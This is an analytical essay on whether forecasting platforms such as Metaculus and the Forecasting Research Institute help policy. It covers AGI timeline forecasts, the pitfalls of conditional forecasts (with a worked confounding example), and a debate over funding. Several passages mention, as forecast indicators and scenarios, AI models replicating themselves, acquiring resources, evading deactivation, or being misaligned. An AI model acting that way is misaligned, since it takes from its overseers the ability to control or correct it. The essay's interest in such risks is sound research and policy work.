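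Dempsey named some limits of forecasting. She told FAS that forecasters need "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to update on new evidence, and the infohazard review reflected the risk that some forecasts could do harm. But in her letters and the FAS interview, she doesn't discuss how to check forecasts of unprecedented events. Others, including Karger and colleagues and Carnegie, have raised that problem. Updating helps if evidence arrives in time, as it did before the invasion of Ukraine.

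### Metaculus's date for general AI

Metaculus has a long-running question on when someone will publicly announce the first general AI system. To count, one unified system must be able to pass several tests. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, describes them. One is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to tell it from a person. The system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many fields and solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews.

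The question opened on Metaculus in August 2020, and its median has moved a long way since.

| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 |
| Late October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 |

The question may already have provided one useful warning. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar quotes a team of forecasters who noticed in 2022 that the median had moved 15 years closer "in recent months" as new language and image models appeared. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022. An official who asked about that shift could have started preparing before most of the public had heard of the technology.

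The later movements are harder to use. The median moved out by three years and came back within about two years, and nobody will know which figure was best until a system passes the tests. The early end of the range may be more useful for planning than the median. In late October 2026, Metaculus showed a range from March 2028 to October 2036, and a safety law that takes four years to pass would miss the earlier date.

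### What the experts and superforecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a large attempt to forecast unprecedented events. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022.

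In an interview in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger said that the experts ended at a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and the superforecasters at 1%. The median date for advanced AI, defined by a list of tests much like Metaculus's, was 2046 among the AI experts and 2060 among the superforecasters.

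Small changes in wording had large effects on the forecasts. According to Hadshar, superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI existed. In a survey after the tournament, which defined AGI as cheap AI that could entirely replace human labour, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070.

The superforecasters and the AI experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance, and the AI experts about 9%. One team had suspected at the time that its forecasts were too low, writing that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". The superforecasters had excellent records on other subjects, but here they did worse than the AI experts.

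Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from the institute's standing panel in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

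The panel's short-range forecasts began to look too low almost immediately. One question used a benchmark from the evaluation group METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks would take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported a system at 3.1 hours. By late 2026, AI had also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

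These results are a reason to distrust the long estimates, because the people who made them expected most of a year's progress to take much longer than it did. The results don't refute a date of 2050, since solving hard problems in mathematics and software falls far short of outperforming strong professionals in every non-physical occupation. The panel's dates are also almost 20 years later than Metaculus's. Much of that gap may come from different definitions of AGI, so an official who asks when AGI will arrive needs to check how each forecast defines it before using the date.

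### Forecasting what can be checked

Karger and colleagues expect forecasters to be most useful one to five years ahead, where people can learn from results and adjust policy in small steps. For AI, that means asking about precursors, such as a benchmark score or an independent finding that a model can copy itself and evade shutdown. Under Dempsey, Metaculus took a similar approach in its project on AI and nuclear command, which produced Wehsener, Walker and colleagues' *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022).

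Precursors help only if people agree on what they mean. In a follow-up to the tournament, Karger and his colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After each participant had done 50 to 100 hours of work, these estimates had barely changed. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the answer to the best short-range question they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point by 2030.

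One indicator did matter to both sides. If independent evaluators concluded that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation, the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. They gave this only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, so it contributes little to the expected convergence. The question is still worth keeping open because both groups said in advance that such a finding would worry them more.

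Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can resolve in time. Two teams of accurate forecasters each predict the other's median, so they get feedback in days instead of decades. This encourages careful thought, but it can reward a mistake that both teams share. In 2022, for example, two teams of superforecasters could have scored very well by predicting each other's mistaken doubts about AI progress.

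Another approach is to break a large risk into steps. Carnegie tried this in three workshops in 2024, where 36 experts estimated the chance that a crisis would cross several thresholds, from 100 further deaths to a nuclear attack on a US state. Small disagreements about each step multiply. Five steps with a 10% chance each give a combined chance of 1 in 100,000, but at 1% each the result is 1 in 10 billion. In one scenario involving China, the estimates of all-out nuclear war differed by 20 orders of magnitude.

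An average of such numbers would be close to meaningless, but the Carnegie Endowment learned from the disagreement where to look. Participants disagreed about which route a crisis would take, and whether its original cause would still matter after the first nuclear use. They agreed more about when an adversary might put its nuclear forces on alert. Their estimates implied a 40% to 45% chance that such an alert, if it happened, would come before the crisis had caused 100 further deaths. Carnegie therefore suggested more work on preventing early alerts. A report on AI risk could likewise publish the full range of estimates and identify the step at which participants begin to disagree.

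Governments can also plan without probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures for British officials, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. It gives no likelihoods, on the grounds that more data and calculation can't resolve deep uncertainty. Officials can test whether a policy would work in all five futures, but they can't use the scenarios to work out how much to spend on preparing for "Take-Off". Short-range forecasts could help by showing which future the world seems to be moving towards.

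Politics may make even that difficult. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI capabilities well did so largely by extending trends on graphs, a method that fails for elections, public anger or US-China relations. Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents but wrongly predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. The later scenario *AI 2027* is roughly on track technically, but it wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

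Two works that share an author are weak evidence, and the Metaculus crowd scored worse on AI questions than its average across all topics, which suggests the opposite. But Nardo is right on the narrower point that a good record of forecasting benchmark scores is little evidence that someone can predict how a parliament will respond to an AI accident. A platform should therefore report its record on political questions separately.

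## Turning forecasts into policy decisions

Dempsey's boldest claim is that forecasts can show officials which policy to choose. In her method, forecasters make two conditional forecasts of an outcome, one assuming that a government adopts a policy and one assuming that it doesn't. Officials treat the difference between the two as the policy's effect. Dempsey called this difference "the delta" in her interview with FAS.

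The difference between forecasts of an outcome with and without a policy can be a bad guide to the policy's effect, even if the forecasts are perfect. Governments usually adopt a policy for a reason, such as a growing danger, and that reason affects the outcome too. Officials also have to use the forecasts, and there is little public evidence that they have, particularly on AI.

### When a forecast can change a decision

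Suppose an inspection scheme costs £5 million and would halve the chance of an accident that would cost £100 million. The scheme is worth its cost if the chance of an accident is above 10%. A forecast that raises an official's estimate from 8% to 12% would therefore reverse the decision, but one that raises it from 20% to 30% would not. The official also needs to know how much the scheme would reduce the chance of an accident, which conditional forecasts are supposed to estimate.

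Dempsey wanted to ask only about policies that a government might realistically adopt. Forecasters could estimate what outlawing all cars tomorrow would do to carbon emissions, she told FAS, but the answer "wouldn't be very useful". Limiting questions to realistic policies also helps with scoring, because nobody can score a forecast that assumes a policy no government will try. But governments often adopt realistic policies in response to events, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the policies from those of the events.

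### The Climate Tipping Points Tournament

Dempsey's main example was the Climate Tipping Points Tournament, which Metaculus and FAS opened on 27 January 2023. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change speeds up or becomes hard to reverse. The organisers wanted to find helpful ones, such as a level of electric-car ownership that would make further growth much easier. Anyone could take part, and Metaculus (2023) said a team of Pro Forecasters would make separate predictions.

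Metaculus' *Climate Tipping Points* (2023) lists 44 questions and a prize pool of $5,000. The first-round questions covered trends, mostly for 2023, 2024, 2025, 2030 and 2035. The main question on the US market, RyanBeck's *What will be the percent of light vehicles sold* (2023), drew 53 forecasters and 13 comments. A Metaculus employee who posts as christian announced the policy and conditional questions on 16 March in *Metaculus's Climate Tipping Points Tournament Enters Round 2* (2023). Dempsey told FAS that Metaculus had never before used conditional forecasts on this scale.

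Several of the new questions were about the share of light vehicles sold in the United States in 2030 that would be zero-emission vehicles (ZEVs), under different assumptions. Metaculus' *Conditional on the number of states adopting ZEV mandates* (2023) had medians of 50.1% and 29.3%, presumably with the higher figure for more states. States are more likely to require electric cars if the cars are already cheap and popular, so an official who attributed the whole 21-point gap to the mandates would probably overestimate their effect. Only ten people had made forecasts, and none had left a comment.

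Metaculus' *Conditional on the number of public charging stations* (2023) had medians of 52.6% and 41.5%. More chargers make electric cars more convenient, but companies also build chargers where they expect more electric cars. A government that paid for the same number of chargers might therefore get much less than the 11-point difference between the medians.

The forecasts were also hard to compare. In Metaculus' *Conditional on gas prices, what will be the percent of light vehicles*, 16 forecasters gave a median of 41.4% if petrol cost more than $3.30 and 31.1% if it didn't. A crowd's overall median must lie between its two conditional medians, so these answers imply an overall forecast of at most 41.4%. The answers about chargers imply at least 41.5%, assuming the two cases cover every possibility. Different people forecasting at different times could easily produce this mismatch, but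 an official would still have no common baseline for ranking policies.

Metaculus knew about the problem of cause and effect. It set aside half the prize money for comments on the second round, and its judges gave higher marks to comments that estimated how much other causes, or reverse causation, affected a forecast. The other half is for accurate forecasts on questions that resolve before 1 March 2027. The forecasts for 2030 resolve too late to earn a prize for accuracy.

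A computer simulation can avoid some of these difficulties by changing one policy while holding everything else fixed. *Simulating Trump EV Policy Change Impacts* (2026) estimates that the Trump administration's 2025 budget law, which removed tax credits for electric vehicles, would by itself cut their projected share of new vehicles in 2030 from 48.0% to 39.4%. It also finds that suspending federal money for chargers would save the least money relative to the drop in adoption. Dempsey had promised this kind of ranking. Its reliability depends on the simulation's assumptions about how buyers respond to prices and chargers, and forecasters could still help by judging whether those assumptions are plausible.

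Neither FAS nor Metaculus seems to have published a report on the tournament's results or named an official who used them.

### How a helpful rule can look harmful

Dempsey said that conditional forecasts would make the relative value of policies "unmistakably clear". A hypothetical example from AI governance shows how they can obscure it instead.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that alarming evidence about a new AI system will appear. The government is 90% likely to adopt a safety rule if the evidence appears and 10% likely to if it doesn't. The rule halves the chance of serious harm, from 20% to 10% if the evidence appears and from 2% to 1% if it doesn't. The table shows what would happen, on average, in 10,000 such situations.

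| Situation | Number | Number with serious harm | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence, rule | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |
| Alarming evidence, no rule | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| No alarming evidence, rule | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| No alarming evidence, no rule | 7,200 | 144 | 2% |
| All with the rule | 2,600 | 188 | 7.2% |
| All without the rule | 7,400 | 184 | 2.5% |

If the government adopted the rule in every situation, the chance of harm would be 2.8%, half the 5.6% it would be if the government never adopted it. Yet a perfect forecaster would put the chance of harm at 7.2% if the government adopts the rule and 2.5% if it doesn't. An official who took the difference between those forecasts as the rule's effect would think the rule nearly triples the danger.

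The forecasts mislead because the government mostly adopts the rule when the danger is already high. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, here the alarming evidence, affects both the policy and the outcome. Better forecasters wouldn't help, because 7.2% and 2.5% are the correct answers to the questions. A proper scoring rule would penalise someone who entered the more useful figures of 2.8% and 5.6%.

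AI laws are likely to follow accidents and worrying test results, so Dempsey's claim is too strong for AI governance, which she considered one of the most important fields. Her claim would hold if the rule's adoption were unrelated to the danger, for example if it depended only on whether parliament ran out of time.

### Separating the policy from the danger

One remedy is to ask forecasters for the chance of harm with and without the rule, first assuming that alarming evidence has appeared and then assuming that it hasn't. They would find that the rule reduces the chance of harm by 10 points in the first case and 1 point in the second, which average 2.8 points when weighted by the chance of each case. A government could also publish what it knows and request forecasts shortly before it decides, so that forecasters learn little from the decision. Those forecasts would be more useful but would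 arrive late.

Asking about each situation separately works only if the question writers know which factors matter. Each extra yes-or-no factor doubles the number of situations, and many will hardly ever occur. In the example, the combination of alarming evidence and no rule has only a 2% chance, so forecasters would rarely learn whether their 20% estimate for it was right. Question writers also have to avoid holding fixed anything the policy changes. If the rule works by preventing small accidents, comparing only situations with the same number of small accidents would hide its benefit.

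Randomisation also accounts for factors that nobody has thought of. The government could commit to letting a coin toss decide whether to adopt the rule one time in ten, and ask for forecasts of harm with and without the rule that apply only if the coin decides. The alarming evidence would then have no influence on adoption, and the difference between the two forecasts would be the rule's real effect. In the example, the overall chance of harm is 3.7% under the normal process and 4.2% under a coin toss, so using the coin one time in ten would raise the chance of harm by only about 0.05 percentage points.

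But a minister could hardly defend rejecting a safety rule by coin toss just after alarming evidence appeared. The forecasters would also know that nine times out of ten their work wouldn't count. Randomisation suits smaller, repeated decisions better, such as which AI companies a regulator inspects first.

The simplest approach is to ask forecasters directly how much the rule would change the chance of harm if everything else stayed the same. This is the question the official cares about, but nobody can score the answer, because the government either adopts the rule or doesn't. The official would have to trust the forecasters' reasoning and their record on other questions, much as with the ordinary expert advice that Dempsey wanted to improve on.

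### Can AI systems do it?

AI systems are much better at ordinary forecasts than at conditional ones. Scott Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute for Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse on these, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional question means.

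The researchers expected gradual improvement. They thought the latest AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether they were better than an average smart person. They planned to measure this better within a few months. Companies such as FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts, but a ministry that bought one in late 2026 couldn't judge it by the AI systems' strong record on ordinary questions.

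AI makes it easier to ask about each situation separately. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human crowd to forecast but manageable for software. At least one company does something like this, though according to Alexander nobody has studied how well it works. Also, only one of the combinations will ever occur.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to get around that. Researchers can load a saved game and play on from it many times, with and without one change, to see both the ordinary outcomes and the change's effect. They can use the game to test whether an AI system distinguishes a policy's effect from the circumstances in which players choose it, but not whether the system understands parliaments or AI companies.

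### What officials did with Metaculus's forecasts

The best evidence that officials used Metaculus's work comes from Virginia. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Metaculus ran the Keep Virginia Safe Tournament with the state's health department and the University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute. According to christian, the department used the forecasts in its planning sessions and shared them with the governor's office, local health staff and epidemiologists across the state.

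Justin Crow, who coordinated foresight and analytics at the department, said that because of the forecasters' work "Virginia was better able to navigate the Delta and Omicron waves". He was congratulating the winners, and he didn't name a decision that the department would otherwise have made differently. The partnership continued with a second tournament offering $20,000 in prizes. The forecasts clearly reached officials, but no one has shown that the climate tournament's forecasts did.

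Metaculus's study of AI in American and Chinese nuclear command was closer to AI governance. Conditional forecasts would need care here, because if China automated part of its command system out of fear of an attack, the chance of war given automation would be high even if the automation added little risk. There is no public sign that either government changed its command systems because of the study.

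### Why useful forecasts are scarce

Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster on Metaculus, argued in 2022 that crowd forecasts need three things to improve important decisions: questions whose answers would affect a decision, forecasts that are accurate and trustworthy enough, and people willing to use them. He found few successes. His possible examples included forecasting in Virginia, COVID-19 forecasts for El Paso's local government, and forecasts sent to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), though he wasn't sure the CDC forecasts had affected any decision.

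Lifland doubted that people's unwillingness to use forecasts was the main obstacle, at least within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. He had seen organisations ask for forecasts and get little they could use. In a well-funded tournament on AI progress, only 25 to 35 people forecast on each question, most questions received few or no comments, and much of the work was extending trends.

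Lifland thought the platforms' incentives were partly to blame. He had spent months forecasting on every Metaculus question due to resolve within a year and a half, because that was how to climb the rankings. Studying a few important questions properly would have helped his ranking less. When he explained his reasoning, other people moved towards his forecast and he lost his advantage, so he had a reason to keep quiet. The climate tournament's comment prizes were meant to correct this, but nobody commented on the question about state mandates.

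Government agencies may have more trouble with the third condition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for the administration taking office in January 2025, acknowledges that earlier attempts to bring probabilities into US intelligence analysis had "fallen flat due in large part to internal politics". One reason, Philip Tetlock suggested at a conference covered by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), is that high-status experts have little to gain from giving a number and risk losing status if they are wrong.

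Under the proposal, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US intelligence agencies, would start a new forecasting programme. A federally funded research centre would run it, and people from bodies such as the National Security Council would help write the questions. In earlier government tournaments, researchers mainly wanted to measure accuracy, so they chose questions that were easy to write and resolve. The new forecasts would go into regular intelligence briefings alongside traditional analysis.

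Having officials help write the questions addresses Lifland's first condition and may make officials more willing to listen to the forecasts. But it could also narrow the questions to options their superiors already like, so an agency should let outsiders add some questions too.

Metaculus's Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, which was created after Dempsey's time there, illustrates how forecasts can address a relevant subject without leading to a policy decision. On *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast, Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss the hub's forecasts of how AI will affect work. The forecasts include a possible fall in total US employment by 2035, more pressure on entry-level workers, and higher wages for a smaller number of jobs. They differ sharply from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official projections.

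A government planning education or unemployment insurance would want to know which projection to believe. It can't wait until 2035 to find out, so shorter-range questions, such as how entry-level hiring will change next year, would be more useful. The main findings are also predictions of what will happen, and don't include estimates of how much a training scheme or a change in licensing rules would help.

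### The dispute over funding

In 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, argued that forecasting had already had enough time and money to prove itself. Its author, formerly the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, estimated that funders linked to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on it. The author credited work on other causes with getting hens out of cages and saving lives from malaria, but saw no comparable case in which forecasts had led to demonstrably better decisions. The author thought people kept funding forecasting partly because it was fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

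An earlier comment on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* also called the visible benefits of funded platforms, including Metaculus, underwhelming for the money. This is a serious criticism of Dempsey's case because she promised help with decisions as well as accurate forecasts.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop* that the institute had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will apply as its models become more capable, and had advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details were confidential. The chief executive has an obvious interest in the outcome, but admitted that the field's impact was "far from the dream I've long had for it" and that fitting conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs remained difficult.

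The reply gives one example that outsiders can partly check. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also found that progress on those benchmarks did little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its public explanation. Its staff told the institute that the forecasts had played a role. The influence on AI funding is documented, though the institute says only that its work "partially inspired" the decision.

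A representative of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, said in the replies to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that the centre had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. The representative agreed that too much money had gone to platforms and research, and argued that funders had neglected helping institutions use forecasts. Neither reply identifies a government decision on AI that changed because of a forecast, and no such case appears to be public.

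Influential forecasts can also make a decision worse. One critic of the institute thought its superforecasters had greatly underestimated the risk of human extinction from AI, and suggested that its advice might have weakened the companies' safety policies. The institute answered that its advice had mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tended to agree. Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the advice and what the companies did with it.

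Nobody sees what an official would have done without a forecast, so it is hard to show that the forecast improved the decision. Showing that a policy worked involves the same difficulty. A researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said in the discussion that most organisations interested in forecasts would do nothing substantive with them. The researcher knew of no randomised trials of forecasts' effect but was working on one. A government agency could start more simply, by having officials write down their plans before seeing a forecast and then recording what they do.
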